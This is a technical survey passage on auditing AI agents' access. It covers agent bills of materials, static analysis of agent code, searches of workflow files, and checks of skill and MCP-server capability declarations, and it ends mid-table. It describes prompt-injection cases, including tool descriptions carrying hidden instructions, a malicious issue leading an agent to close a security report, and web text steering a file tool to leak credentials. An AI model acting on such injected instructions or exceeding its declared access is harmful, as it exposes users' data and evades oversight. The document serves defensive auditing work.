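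Model providers such as Anthropic don't give customers the weights of their closed models, so customers can't compute a digest of them. Chu suggests that the provider issue a signed certificate that ties the model's name to a fixed version of its service, though the customer would then have to trust the provider. Chu presents no tool that generates these inventories, but the survey's supplementary material includes a schema and a validator with 12 tests. The sample server entry has no credential, so an entry for the release agent's pull-request server could list the permitted operations but not the token used to perform them.

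The Semantic MCP-BOM in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) covers the information a model receives about a tool. The paper starts from the fact that an agent reads a tool's description before deciding what to do. An instruction in that description to always send reports to a certain address therefore works as a policy, even if the developer meant it as help text. The inventory stores each tool's description and argument schema, labels risky arguments such as recipients, and marks whether the tool is a source of sensitive data, a sink that can send data out, or both. It also records validation, approval hooks and logging.

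Hao and Tan tested these fields on deliberately weak email, document and cryptocurrency servers and on improved versions of them. They looked for four mistakes: instructions hidden in descriptions, unrestricted arguments, missing logs and unvalidated inputs. Neither an inventory of components nor one with only argument schemas revealed any of the 12 real cases. Checks using the full set of fields found all 12 but also raised nine false alarms in the 12 clean cases, for an F1 score of 0.727. Flagging everything would have scored 0.667, so the main benefit is that the inventory contains the relevant information, while the rules that interpret it still need work.

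Their results also show that a better inventory does not necessarily make an agent safer. For the document server, a risk measure calculated from the inventory fell from 15.75 to 5.40 after the improvements. But in a separate, small test of 36 runs, the share of successful attacks rose from 8.3 to 25 percent. Hao and Tan accept that a static inventory cannot reveal some problems. It can show that an agent has both a source and a sink, but only a trace of a run can show that data went from one to the other.

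*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a scheme that focuses on change over time. Every agent, prompt, tool and policy is a configuration item with its own identity. Changing an item creates a new revision with a digest and leaves the old revision intact. Relationships between items have a type and a direction, so "agent uses tool" is different from "policy applies to agent". Each type limits which items it can connect. A release baseline is a fixed set of exact revisions and their relationships. Observations from a run link to the revisions that were in use but can't alter them.

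A program can use these relationships to work out what a change affects. It starts from the changed revision and passes an impact level along the dependencies, for example from a tool to the agents that use it. The levels come from a finite ordered set and can only rise, so the process always ends. Quessadda-Vial proves that there is a single least result consistent with the starting levels. A Python implementation reads configurations from the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

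This design comes closest to a record of bindings because it has an entry for the relationship itself. But its digests cover only the content of the records, so the remote pull-request server can change without changing the baseline.

### Write access to the issue tracker

Suppose the team wants the release agent to close the issues that a new version resolves. A maintainer enables a tool for updating issues and replaces the service account's token with one that has write access. The secret is still called `TRACKER_TOKEN`, so the lock file's list of secrets doesn't change.

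The entry for version 2.4 of the library, with field names invented for this example, was:

```yaml
agent: release-agent
tool: issue-tracker
operations: [read_issues]
credential: TRACKER_TOKEN
credential_scope: read issues in one project
side_effects: none
approval_per_call: not applicable
call_log: unknown
last_review: "2.4"
```

For version 2.5 the maintainer writes:

```yaml
agent: release-agent
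tool: issue-tracker
operations: [read_issues, update_issue]
credential: TRACKER_TOKEN
credential_scope: read and write issues in one project
side_effects: edits and closes issues
approval_per_call: none
call_log: unknown
last_review: "2.4"
```

A comparison finds four differences, and each leads to a question for the reviewer.

| Field | Difference | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `operations` | Adds `update_issue` | Does the agent need to edit issues, or only to close them? |
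| `credential_scope` | Adds writing | Can the tracker issue a narrower token? |
| `side_effects` | From none to editing and closing | Can the team find and undo a wrong edit? |
| `approval_per_call` | From not applicable to none | Should a person confirm each change? |

The pipeline should hold version 2.5 until someone other than the maintainer who made the change answers these questions. Before the change, a malicious instruction in an issue could at worst lead to a bad pull request, which a person would review before merging. Now the same instruction could lead the agent to close a security report without needing approval. The agent also reads issues to decide what the next version should contain, so text it writes in one run can influence a later run, and the tracker has become both a source and a sink in Hao and Tan's terms.

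The `call_log` field is still unknown. This was a small problem while the agent could only read issues, but it is serious now that the agent can edit them, because the team may have no record of which ones it changed. Comparing each field with its previous value would miss the problem because `call_log` hasn't changed, so the review needs a rule that combines fields, such as requiring a log for any tool that writes.

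The reviewer might well refuse the new access. GitHub Agentic Workflows can run a separate job at the agent's request, and the team already uses one for publishing. A similar job could close only the issues named in a merged pull request, and the agent could keep its read-only token. If the team accepts the change instead, the baseline for version 2.5 would point to the new revision of the binding, and the baseline for 2.4 would still point to the old one. Someone who later investigates version 2.4 would see the access that the team declared at the time.

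### An inventory contains what its author believes

The maintainer could also have replaced the token and forgotten to update the inventory. The entries for 2.4 and 2.5 would then differ only in the version, so the comparison would find no new access and the release would go ahead.

The main objection to agent bills of materials, including every design above, is that their declarations may be incomplete or false. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations and that incomplete inventories can obscure risk. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem with existing AI inventories. Developers describe their own models, and the AI extensions of SPDX and CycloneDX have no cryptographic link between a component and the statements about it. Their format adds signatures and digests, which can show who made a statement and whether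 the component has changed since, but a signed statement about a token's scope can still be false.

An inventory still gives later checks something definite to test. An auditor can check an entry such as "read issues in one project" by looking up the token's permissions in the tracker, or by using the token to try to edit a test issue, which the tracker should refuse. Similarly, if the team marks its list of the agent's tools as complete, the unlisted search server on the laptop is enough to show that it isn't. The wildcard in the previous section, which allowed every tool on a server, cannot be checked this way.

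An inventory is more useful if it shows where each claim came from. CycloneDX 2.0 is supposed to record the technique, tool, evidence, time and responsible party behind every claim, and to allow a supplier's conclusion to be listed alongside an independent auditor's. A reader could then tell a scope that the maintainer typed from one that a program read from the tracker. Programs can also generate part of an inventory from an agent's source code, and signed tool identities can link an entry to a particular server.

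The reply works only if someone does the checks. Until then, a precise entry may do harm, because a reviewer who sees "read issues in one project" has less reason to open the tracker's settings than one who sees "unknown".

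## Finding access that was never declared

An auditor can check an inventory entry against the service it describes, but if nobody wrote the entry, the auditor first has to discover that the access exists. An undeclared binding is access that the agent has but no declaration under review mentions. The search server on the developer's laptop is an undeclared binding for a colleague who reviews only the repository.

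An inventory's completeness is the share of the agent's bindings that it lists, out of all those the agent has when the inventory is taken. This is D/(D + M), where D is the number of real bindings listed and M is the number missing. The release agent's repository shows three of four bindings, or 75 percent. We can calculate this figure only because the example is invented and comes with a full list. In a real audit, D is easy to count but M is unknown.

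### Estimating how much a search missed

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) addresses the same problem for document searches in law, medicine and patents. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search returned. Nobody can read millions of documents to find the total, so an assessor draws a random sample from those the search did not return, counts the relevant ones and scales the count up. Lawyers call this an elusion test. ACEDS, a professional body for electronic evidence, says in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* that the test is joining or even displacing older ways of validating a search.

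The method also applies to agents. Suppose a company has 2,000 workflow files and its scanner flags 60 of them as running an agent. People read all 60 and confirm that they do. An auditor then reads a random sample of 200 from the other 1,940.

If two of the 200 run an agent, the estimate is 1,940 × 2/200, or about 19 missed files, and the scanner's recall is 60/(60 + 19), or 76 percent. Two hits are too few for a precise estimate, though. The true rate among the unflagged files could be as high as 3.1 percent, since a sample of 200 would then still have about a 5 percent chance of containing two or fewer files that run an agent. At that rate, the scanner would have missed 60 files and its recall would be 50 percent.

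If none of the 200 files runs an agent, the same arithmetic gives zero missed files and perfect recall, which Webber warns is misleading. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in 200 files is $(1-p)^{200}$, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 1.5 percent. So the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the scanner missed at most 29 files. The upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, so halving it requires reading about twice as many files.

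| Agents found in the sample of 200 | Estimated misses | Upper bound on misses | Recall at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 67% |
| 2 | 19 | 60 | 50% |

These bounds are slightly cautious, because the formula ignores that the sample is a tenth of the pile. In an example from Webber, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 more among 100,000 others, so its recall is 25 percent. About one in twenty random samples of 100 from the unreturned documents would contain no relevant ones, and a naive reading would wrongly conclude that the search had missed nothing.

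The flagged files need checking as well. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cautions that reviewing only the rejected items can lead to an overestimate of recall. If only 45 of the 60 flagged files actually ran an agent, the 67 percent recall in the table would fall to 61 percent.

A sample also describes only the set of files it was drawn from. The company's 1,940 files do not include `~/.claude.json` on someone's laptop, so reading all of them would not reveal the search server. Researchers have built separate tools for agent code, repositories and developers' machines, and each tool misses some access.

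### Reconstructing access from an agent's code

Ordinary static analysers examine source code without running it and follow its function calls. This works poorly for agents because a developer typically gives a framework a list of tools and the model chooses among them while the program runs, so the code may contain no direct call from the agent to the tool.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser for this kind of program. It turns Python code into a graph with six types of node and three types of link. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory, and control policies such as a required approval. Component links record what an agent is assembled from, control-flow links record what it can call or hand work to, and data-flow links record where information can travel.

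Their worked example has two agents. ResearchAgent has a web search tool. OpsAgent has a tool that sends email through an MCP server, and a setting on that tool requires approval for every use. ResearchAgent can hand a task over to OpsAgent, and the run attaches a stored session through which the two agents share memory. AgentFlow analyses the program in stages:

1. It recognises the framework's own constructs, such as the one that creates an agent or registers a function as a tool. Wang and colleagues described 143 of these across five frameworks.
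2. It resolves aliases. The tool list of OpsAgent contains only the variable `send_email`, so the analyser traces that name back to the definition, where it finds the server and the approval setting.
3. It records the results as simple facts, for example that OpsAgent may call the email tool and that an approval policy guards the call.
4. It links the parts inside each agent, then adds the links between agents.

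A list of this program's components would name two agents, a model, two tools and a memory store. It wouldn't show which agent can send email. The two tool lists in the code would help, but a reviewer could conclude from them that ResearchAgent can only search the web. The graph contains a path from ResearchAgent through the handover to OpsAgent, then through the approval step to the email tool. A request to ResearchAgent can therefore result in an email if someone approves it.

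AgentFlow cannot predict which paths the model will take, so it includes every path the program permits. Wang and colleagues list this as a source of false positives. But it is mostly an advantage for an inventory of access, since a binding concerns what an agent could do.

They compared AgentFlow with three existing tools that generate bills of materials, on 100 open-source projects.

| Tool | Components listed | Relationships | Links from an agent to a tool, MCP server or skill |
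| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 1,008 | 403 |
| Cisco | 141 | 22 | 0 |
| Drako | 971 | 107, none an explicit agent link | 0 |
| Trusera | 3,615 | 0 | 0 |

Trusera's tool produced the longest inventory but was the least useful for tracing access. It listed no agents, and most of its entries were models, software packages and similar items. Of the 22 relationships Cisco's tool reported, 20 connected an agent to its model. These counts measure only output, so they don't show how many of AgentFlow's 1,008 links are correct or how many real links it missed.

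AgentFlow searched 5,399 projects for paths by which text in a prompt could reach the arguments of a sensitive tool, and reported them in 238. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, for instance because it only read a file or ran a read-only database query. So 98 of the 100 reports correctly identified a tool that an agent could reach.

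The researchers also read 100 agents that had privileged capabilities but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found 9 missed risks. With a sample of this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 16 percent. Missed risks are a narrower measure than missed bindings, since AgentFlow may have found an agent's tool but missed the path from the prompt.

AgentFlow didn't recognise wrappers that some developers had written around the function that runs shell commands, or single wrappers around several tools. Other misses involved ways of attaching tools that are specific to the LangGraph framework, or programs that attached tools at run time or coordinated their agents with custom code. For example, an agent may request a list of tools from an MCP server at startup and pass on whatever the server returns. The source code then contains the request but none of the tool names,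 so no analysis of that source alone can find them.

Reading configuration without code, by contrast, can produce false warnings, because a tool that seems to be missing from one file is often defined in another. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a paper on a formal language for composing agents, tested a checker that looks for faults in agents' configuration files. Only 54 percent of its warnings were correct when it read the configuration alone, against 96 percent when it also read the Python code in the same repository. For the CrewAI framework, where developers define tools in Python, the figure rose from 5 to 100 percent.

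A failed analysis can also look like an empty result. In a smaller comparison on 60 projects, a tool called Agentic Radar failed on 29, while AgentFlow timed out on one. If a company scans hundreds of repositories and keeps only the findings, it can't later tell which agents had no tools and which projects the scanner failed to analyze.

AgentFlow covers only Python and five frameworks, and Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code from its scope. Many agents in software delivery are such products, and a workflow starts them with a line or two of configuration.

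### Searching workflow histories

The workflow file is the obvious place to look for these agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues built the GHAgentCI dataset by searching the workflow histories of GitHub repositories with a tool called cai-miner. They started with 196,938 repositories that had at least 300 commits and recent activity, regardless of whether they used agents. In 6,345 of them, about 3 percent, the tool found a workflow that had run or configured a coding agent at some point. The share was 7.9 percent among repositories less than a year old and 2.6 percent among older ones.

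The tool compares each version of a workflow with a catalogue covering 12 named agents. Strong evidence includes a vendor's ready-made action, a command like `claude -p` or the header of a compiled GitHub Agentic Workflow. A variable called `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is weak evidence, because an ordinary application that calls a language model may need one too. Only strong evidence counts towards the 6,345.

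To test the catalogue, two researchers independently read 576 matches without seeing the tool's verdict.

| Evidence | Matches read | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header of a GitHub Agentic Workflow | 80 | 98.8% |
| Vendor's ready-made action | 128 | 96.1% |
| Copilot's reserved setup file | 30 | 86.7% |
| Shell command | 116 | 81.9% |
| General AI action from GitHub's marketplace | 96 | 51.0% |
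| File that the tool could not parse | 30 | 46.7% |
| Weak evidence only | 96 | 42.7% |

For the setup file, "confirmed" means a valid configuration for the agent, because the file prepares Copilot's environment but doesn't start Copilot. Some of the false matches among shell commands installed an agent or mentioned its name without running it.

In the last row, 41 of the 96 matches with only weak evidence did involve a running agent. The dataset's main count leaves out these weak matches, which is sensible for a study of adoption, where false positives would inflate the result. An auditor who wants a complete list of undeclared access would do better to read the weak matches by hand.

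Once the tool has found a workflow, it can also record the limits that the file declares. Among workflows that an issue or a comment can start, 85 percent restrict who may trigger them. These workflows pin 24 percent of the vendor actions they use by digest. Only 19 percent explicitly declare the permissions of the job's token. In the other 81 percent, the job still has a token, but its scope comes from the defaults in the repository's or organization's settings, so a reader of the workflow file knows that the access exists but not how far it extends. Scheduled and manually started workflows restrict who can start them less often and declare permissions more often.

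Another 327 workflows use a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which can expose the repository's secrets to a run that starts from an outsider's copy of the code. Only 55 percent of these workflows restrict who can trigger them.

Ogenrwot and colleagues also looked for agents that the tool had missed. They randomly sampled 772 repositories with workflows, searched them again, and read 200 unflagged workflows that contained broad keywords such as `llm` or `agent`. Eleven of the 200 (5.5 percent, 95 percent interval 3.1 to 9.6) ran an agent.

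The 94.5 percent figure is the share of rejected workflows that were not agents. The researchers state that it is not a recall rate, so it does not mean that the tool finds 94.5 percent of agents. Recall also depends on how many workflows the tool rejects. If the tool correctly flags 500 agent workflows at a company and leaves 1,000 workflows with the keywords unflagged, 5.5 percent of which are agents, it has missed 55 agents and its recall is 90 percent. If it leaves 10,000 unflagged, the same rate means 550 misses and a recall of 48 percent.

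The keywords probably made misses easier to find than in a random sample of unflagged workflows, but they also excluded some misses. If a workflow runs `./scripts/review.sh` and that script calls `claude -p`, the workflow file may contain none of the keywords. The tool can miss agents called through wrapper scripts like this one, composite actions (bundles of steps), and reusable workflows in other repositories. It reads only the default branch, and it detects what a workflow declares, not whether the agent ever ran.

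The results of even a good search go out of date quickly. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of repositories lose all their detected agent workflows within a month, and 44 percent within a year. Some of these repositories may still use an agent, because a team that moves its agent into a reusable workflow elsewhere appears to have abandoned it.

Auditors can search for MCP configuration files as well as workflow files. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, requested twelve fixed paths, such as `.mcp.json` and `.cursor/mcp.json`, from the default branch of each repository that seemed to use MCP. They extracted 9,200 server declarations and could match 5,975 to a known server project. For the remaining 35 percent, an auditor would have a name and a launch command or address, but could not readily tell what the server is. Twelve paths will also miss some configurations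 entirely, because the file names that Majeed and colleagues found in applications vary so much.

Tounoussi and colleagues also collected lists of tools by connecting to servers. They warn against drawing conclusions when no tools are recorded for a server, because it may have refused the connection or needed a credential.

### Looking on developers' machines

Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. They examine whether an organization can find unapproved agents on its Windows laptops.

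The program Agent Detector takes a snapshot of a machine's running processes, open network connections, recently looked-up host names, installed software, configuration files in the user's profile and traces of past use. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 known tools and 184 entries for the network addresses of AI services. A home-made script has no product name to match, so the detector reports a probable agent if a process is connected to a model and has started a shell.

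The connection to a model is essential for telling an agent from an ordinary script. A script that polls a web service and runs commands looks the same from outside whether the service is a language model or a package index. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins. They tested two simple rules based only on whether a process had an encrypted connection and a shell. Both rules flagged all three twins in the test, as well as an ordinary `npm install`.

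The test used one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents (such as a standalone MCP server) and 9 harmless workloads. Canale and Soulis ran it five times with ordinary user rights. Agent Detector found each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it found two of them in only three of the five. It flagged none of the harmless workloads.

Because the test had only 12 agents, a detector that found them all could still have a true detection rate as low as 74 percent. The conditions also favoured the detector. It scanned each agent within seconds of its start, rather than once an hour as in production, and Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test. They say the test is too small to rank detectors and is better at showing where each kind of evidence fails.

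In tests designed to expose those failures, the detector missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue. It also missed one that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and one inside WSL 2, the Linux environment on Windows. In 40 scans at random times, it detected an intermittently connected agent 15 times. Some providers share their network addresses with unrelated services. To recognise a connection to one of them, the detector needs the host name, which Windows kept cached for five minutes at most. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that has kept such a connection open for longer.

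Known products such as Claude Code are easier to detect because they leave installed files and configuration behind when they aren't running. But the detector's file check reads only profile files, so it would miss the search server's entry if the developer moved it into an `.mcp.json` inside the project folder. A search of the repository would miss it too if the developer didn't commit that file. The server might still show up as a running process if its command line looked like an MCP server's.

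### Permissions in local settings files

A list of the agents and servers on a laptop doesn't show what each agent may do without asking. Claude Code stores these permissions in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which developers normally keep out of the repository, so reviewers don't see it. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of these files that developers had published on GitHub anyway.

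| Permission | Share of files |
| --- | --- |
| Delete files with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Fetch from or send to any web address with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Push commits with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |

Only 1.1 percent of the files contained a deny rule. Some permissions also allow more than they appear to. The `find` command, which 29.0 percent of the files allowed, has an option that runs any other command on the files it finds, so a developer who meant to allow only searching has also allowed those commands.

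UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates the data. The sample includes only developers who published a file that most keep private, and there is no reason to expect their habits to match everyone else's. Permission to run `rm` without a prompt is also some way short of unrestricted access. The survey is still good evidence that such broad permissions are common in the files reviewers can see.

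Suppose the release team's developer has allowed `git push` in this way. The agent on the laptop can then push, without confirmation, to any repository that the developer's Git credentials cover. This would be a fifth binding, with a wider reach than the pull-request server. It wouldn't appear in the team's workflow file or in `~/.claude.json`.

### Which search finds which binding

For the release agent's original four bindings, the methods divide up as follows.

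| Binding | Method that should find it | What the method leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue tracker | Workflow search, from the header | Scope of `TRACKER_TOKEN` |
| Pull-request server | Workflow search, from the header | The server's own credential for the code host |
| Package registry | Workflow search, from the publishing job and its secret | Which packages the token covers |
| Search server | Scan of the laptop, if it runs Windows | Scope of the API key |

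The workflow search does well because the team uses GitHub Agentic Workflows, whose headers cai-miner can parse in detail. In an ordinary workflow that calls `claude -p`, cai-miner would detect the agent but might extract little about its servers. AgentFlow would find none of the four bindings, because the release agent is Claude Code, not a Python program. If the team rebuilt the agent in one of the supported frameworks, AgentFlow could link it to each tool named in the code. The search of fixed MCP paths would find nothing, because the repository has no file at any of them.

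None of these methods can find certain kinds of access, such as a Slack connector that the developer has authorized in a claude.ai account. Someone has to open the account's settings to find the connector.

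## Checking declared access against what the code can do

Even when a search has found every tool and skill an agent can use, their descriptions may be wrong. Suppose the release team gives its agent a skill called `release-notes`, which reads the merged changes and adds a summary to the library's changelog. Its declaration lists only reading files, but its script also writes to the changelog. An auditor can find this mismatch before the skill runs by comparing the declaration with the code.

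### Four outcomes of the comparison

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the set D of capabilities that a skill's documentation declares with the set C of capabilities that its code implements. Each capability pairs a resource with a level of access, such as ⟨files, write⟩. The declaration conforms to the code if the two sets are equal.

| Outcome | Relation | Example: declared | Example: implemented |
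| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | D = C | Read and write files | Read and write files |
| Over-declaration | D ⊃ C | Read and write files, use the network | Read and write files |
| Under-declaration | C ⊃ D | Read files | Read and write files |
| Mixed | The sets overlap, and each contains something the other lacks | Read files, use the network | Read and write files |

The `release-notes` skill is under-declared, as is any skill that declares nothing but can do something, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The four classes leave out the case where a skill declares only network access and its code only reads files, because "mixed" requires the two sets to overlap. An auditor would sensibly treat this case as mixed too.

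The result also depends on how specific the pairs are. If the skill declared ⟨files, write⟩, it would conform even if its script could overwrite every file in the repository, because the pair doesn't specify which files.

Guo and colleagues built an auditing system based on this comparison. One program extracts capabilities from the documentation and another from the code, with help from a language model. The system then translates both lists into the same vocabulary, since "save a summary" in the documentation may correspond to a call to `open()` in the code.

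They audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and gave 30.4 percent a conditional verdict, which calls for manual review. The paper's headline failure rate of over 90 percent includes the 59.8 percent that the system approved with minor findings. The verdicts also cover malicious code and risky combinations of skills, so they don't show how many skills fell into each of the four classes. They depend heavily on the model used. On the same 20 skills, the share of conditional verdicts ranged from 5 percent with two models to 45 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

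### Why a skill can do more than it lists

Phone app developers have tended to declare more permissions than their apps need. An Android app lists the permissions it needs, and the operating system blocks the rest. Developers soon notice a missing permission because the app stops working, but they may never notice an unnecessary one. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found the same habit among developers of browser extensions and voice assistants.

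The optional `allowed-tools` list in a skill's metadata names the tools that the agent may use without asking, but in at least one major agent every other tool stays available. If the author of `release-notes` listed only the tool for reading files, the agent could still edit the changelog after the usual confirmation prompt. If the list includes the shell, a script that the agent starts there can do whatever the user's account allows. Nothing breaks when the list is too short, so the author has little reason to complete it.

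Declaring too many tools has a more direct effect here than declaring too few, because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Declaring too few misleads reviewers but leaves the prompts in place.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes an Android-style manifest for skills, with a program that translates each tool call into a capability and controls it at run time. A skill that declares less access than it needs would then fail in use. If skill authors responded as app developers did, they would probably declare too much access more often than too little.

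### What 6,309 skill listings declare

Pandey and colleagues measured how accurate the existing declarations are. In July and August 2026, they scanned 3,947 listings from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those nobody uses. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic.

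Half of the listings could run shell commands. The scanner found evidence of file reading in 35 percent, file writing and network access in 31 percent each, and credential access in 13 percent. But only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable metadata (12.7 percent) listed any tools in `allowed-tools`. These 770 fall into the four outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Listings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
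| Match | 166 | 22% |
| Over-declaration only | 147 | 19% |
| Under-declaration only | 300 | 39% |
| Both | 157 | 20% |

Of the listings that declared their access, 59 percent left something out. Authors most often omitted shell and network access, but tended to list file reading even when the skill didn't need it. Authors on ClawHub declared access nearly twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88 percent of their declarations were incomplete, compared with 31 percent on skillsmp.

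The 166 matches show agreement only on the five kinds of capability that both the field and the scanner can express. The field has no term for reading credentials or environment variables, so a skill counted as a match may still read an API key.

The sandbox runs are consistent with this but add little evidence. Of the listings that declared access, 91 used a capability that the field can express, and 54 of these used one they hadn't declared. Most skills ran only once, with no comparison run of the agent alone. In the few comparison runs, the agent used the shell even without the skill, so some of the undeclared activity may have come from the agent rather than the skill.

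Metano Labs, which employs three of the paper's five authors, built the scanner. No one has independently checked its capability labels, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. The low rate of declaration is more reliable because measuring it only requires reading a field.

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, got a larger sample by counting ordinary descriptions as declarations. They compared the metadata of 49,943 skills, including its prose, with the skills' code and instructions, using a list of 29 capabilities. They found at least one mismatch in 80.0 percent of the skills. Of the 250,706 mismatches, 135,187 were capabilities that a skill had but didn't declare. So prose descriptions don't make up for the missing lists, although a list of 29 capabilities gives a skill's author many chances to leave one out.

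### What a soundness theorem guarantees

A scanner that reports no mismatch may have missed one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, an analyser designed so that a report of no mismatch comes with a guarantee.

SkillFortify gives a skill one of four access levels for each of eight resources, including files, the network, the shell and environment variables:

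$$\text{NONE} \sqsubseteq \text{READ} \sqsubseteq \text{WRITE} \sqsubseteq \text{ADMIN}$$

The symbol ⊑ means "is no higher than". For a skill s and a resource r, $Cap_D(s)(r)$ is the level that the author declares and $Cap_I(s)(r)$ is the level that the analyser infers from the skill's contents. A violation is any resource for which the inferred level exceeds the declared one:

$$Viol(s) = \{\, r \mid Cap_I(s)(r) \not\sqsubseteq Cap_D(s)(r) \,\}$$

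The theorem is that if $Viol(s)$ is empty, then in every run of the skill, every access to a resource r at level ℓ satisfies

$$\ell \sqsubseteq Cap_D(s)(r)$$

The theorem means that if the analyser finds no violation, no run exceeds the declared level. For `release-notes`, the author declared READ for files, but the analyser would infer WRITE, which is a violation. If the author changed the declaration to WRITE and no other resource exceeded its declared level, the theorem would apply.

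The proof has two steps. The analyser never infers a level lower than the skill really uses, so $\ell \sqsubseteq Cap_I(s)(r)$. If there are no violations, $Cap_I(s)(r) \sqsubseteq Cap_D(s)(r)$, and therefore $\ell \sqsubseteq Cap_D(s)(r)$. The second step only compares inferred access with declared access, so the guarantee depends on the analyser never inferring too low a level.

To satisfy the first step, the analyser errs towards inferring too much access, which is called over-approximation. It counts any web address in a skill as at least READ access to the network, and any shell command as WRITE access to the shell. This causes false alarms. If the instructions for `release-notes` link to a style guide that the script never opens, the analyser will infer network access that the skill doesn't use. Guessing which links matter would cause fewer false alarms, but a wrong guess would break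 the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the operations that SkillFortify can extract from the skill. SkillFortify may miss a command that a script assembles from pieces of text while it runs. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a language model does after reading the skill's instructions. The access levels are coarse, so a skill with WRITE access to files may write to any file that the account can change.

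Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. The test measured malware detection, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, and matching known malicious patterns was enough to find all 250. The theorem doesn't guarantee zero false alarms either. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, an analyser that overestimates what code can do should, if anything, produce some, and real skills that routinely use the shell and the network would be a harder test than generated ones.

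In practice, few skill authors declare the capabilities that the theorem relies on. SkillFortify checks for violations only when they do, and seven out of eight listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample declared no capabilities.

### An undeclared write to a cache

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, works through an example with more precise capabilities, which include specific web addresses and folders. The skill fetches and summarises a web page. Its manifest declares that it may contact addresses under `example.com` and read from the `.cache` folder.

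The static analysis finds that the skill's Python script can fetch a page from `example.com`, save it in `.cache`, and read it back to summarise it. The manifest doesn't mention saving the page. The developer can either add the write to the manifest or change the script so that it doesn't save the page, for instance by keeping it in memory.

| Version | Declared | Implemented | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
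| Original | Contact `example.com`, read the cache | Contact `example.com`, read and write the cache | Under-declaration |
| Longer manifest | Contact `example.com`, read and write the cache | The same | Match |
| Script that keeps the page in memory | Contact `example.com`, read the cache | Contact `example.com` | Over-declaration |

Adding a line to the manifest is quicker and keeps the cache, which saves fetching a page twice. Rewriting the script leaves the skill with less access, but the developer must also delete the permission to read the cache, or the manifest will declare access the script no longer uses. Metere considers over-declaration acceptable because anyone can see it in the manifest. That is reasonable if the manifest only sets an upper limit on access, but not for `allowed-tools`, where each unnecessary entry removes a permission prompt.

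In the example, the missing line is added to the manifest and the skill goes through two more checks. In the first, the program that runs the agent refuses any tool call whose capability isn't in the manifest. This covers calls the language model makes directly, which static analysis of the scripts misses. The check doesn't cover what a script does once it has started, so Metere needs static analysis too. In the second check, a solver searches for any sequence of up to 100 calls that could change something without leaving a matching entry in the audit log. It finds none, so the agent may take the declared actions without asking a person each time.

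Metere's conclusion is slightly too strong. The paper's definition of containment requires every capability in a session's record to be declared. That record includes calls that the program refused, so a session fails the definition if the model merely requests an undeclared capability. The argument does support the weaker property that no undeclared action takes place, which is probably the one that matters to the team.

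The software published with the paper also falls short of the example. By default it finds capabilities by matching text patterns, which can miss a call that a developer has wrapped in another function. It checks sequences by listing them all, and with three declared capabilities there are 4<sup>100</sup> sequences of 100 calls, so it could check only much shorter sessions.

None of these checks would stop the model from repeating confidential information in its reply to the user, because an ordinary message doesn't use any capability.

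### MCP servers that reach files outside their limits

A tool's description often leaves out which files it may open. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in MCP servers that run on the user's machine. Such a server normally has the same file access as the user who started it. The user may have to approve a call, but approval doesn't confine the server to a folder. If text on a web page misleads the agent into passing the wrong file path, a harmless-looking tool may return the contents of a private file. The search server on the release developer's laptop also has this access, however narrow its tools' descriptions are.

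Let Reach(t) be everything that a tool t can read or write when an outsider influences its arguments. Let B(t; d) be the access that the tool's description and its deployment d justify. The tool has the flaw if Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d). B corresponds to the declared set D, but usually nobody has written B down, so the researchers had to infer it.

The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries. Many were remote, unavailable or impossible to start, which left 4,806 for closer study. A language model searched the source code for tools that pass a path to a file operation without an adequate check. It returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818. For each candidate the researchers tested, a model drafted the boundary B from the tool's description, its arguments and the way the server starts, and the system then added the files the code needs to run.

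The researchers then placed a fake credential outside the boundary and made three calls.

| Call | Sandbox that enforces the boundary | Result needed to confirm the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
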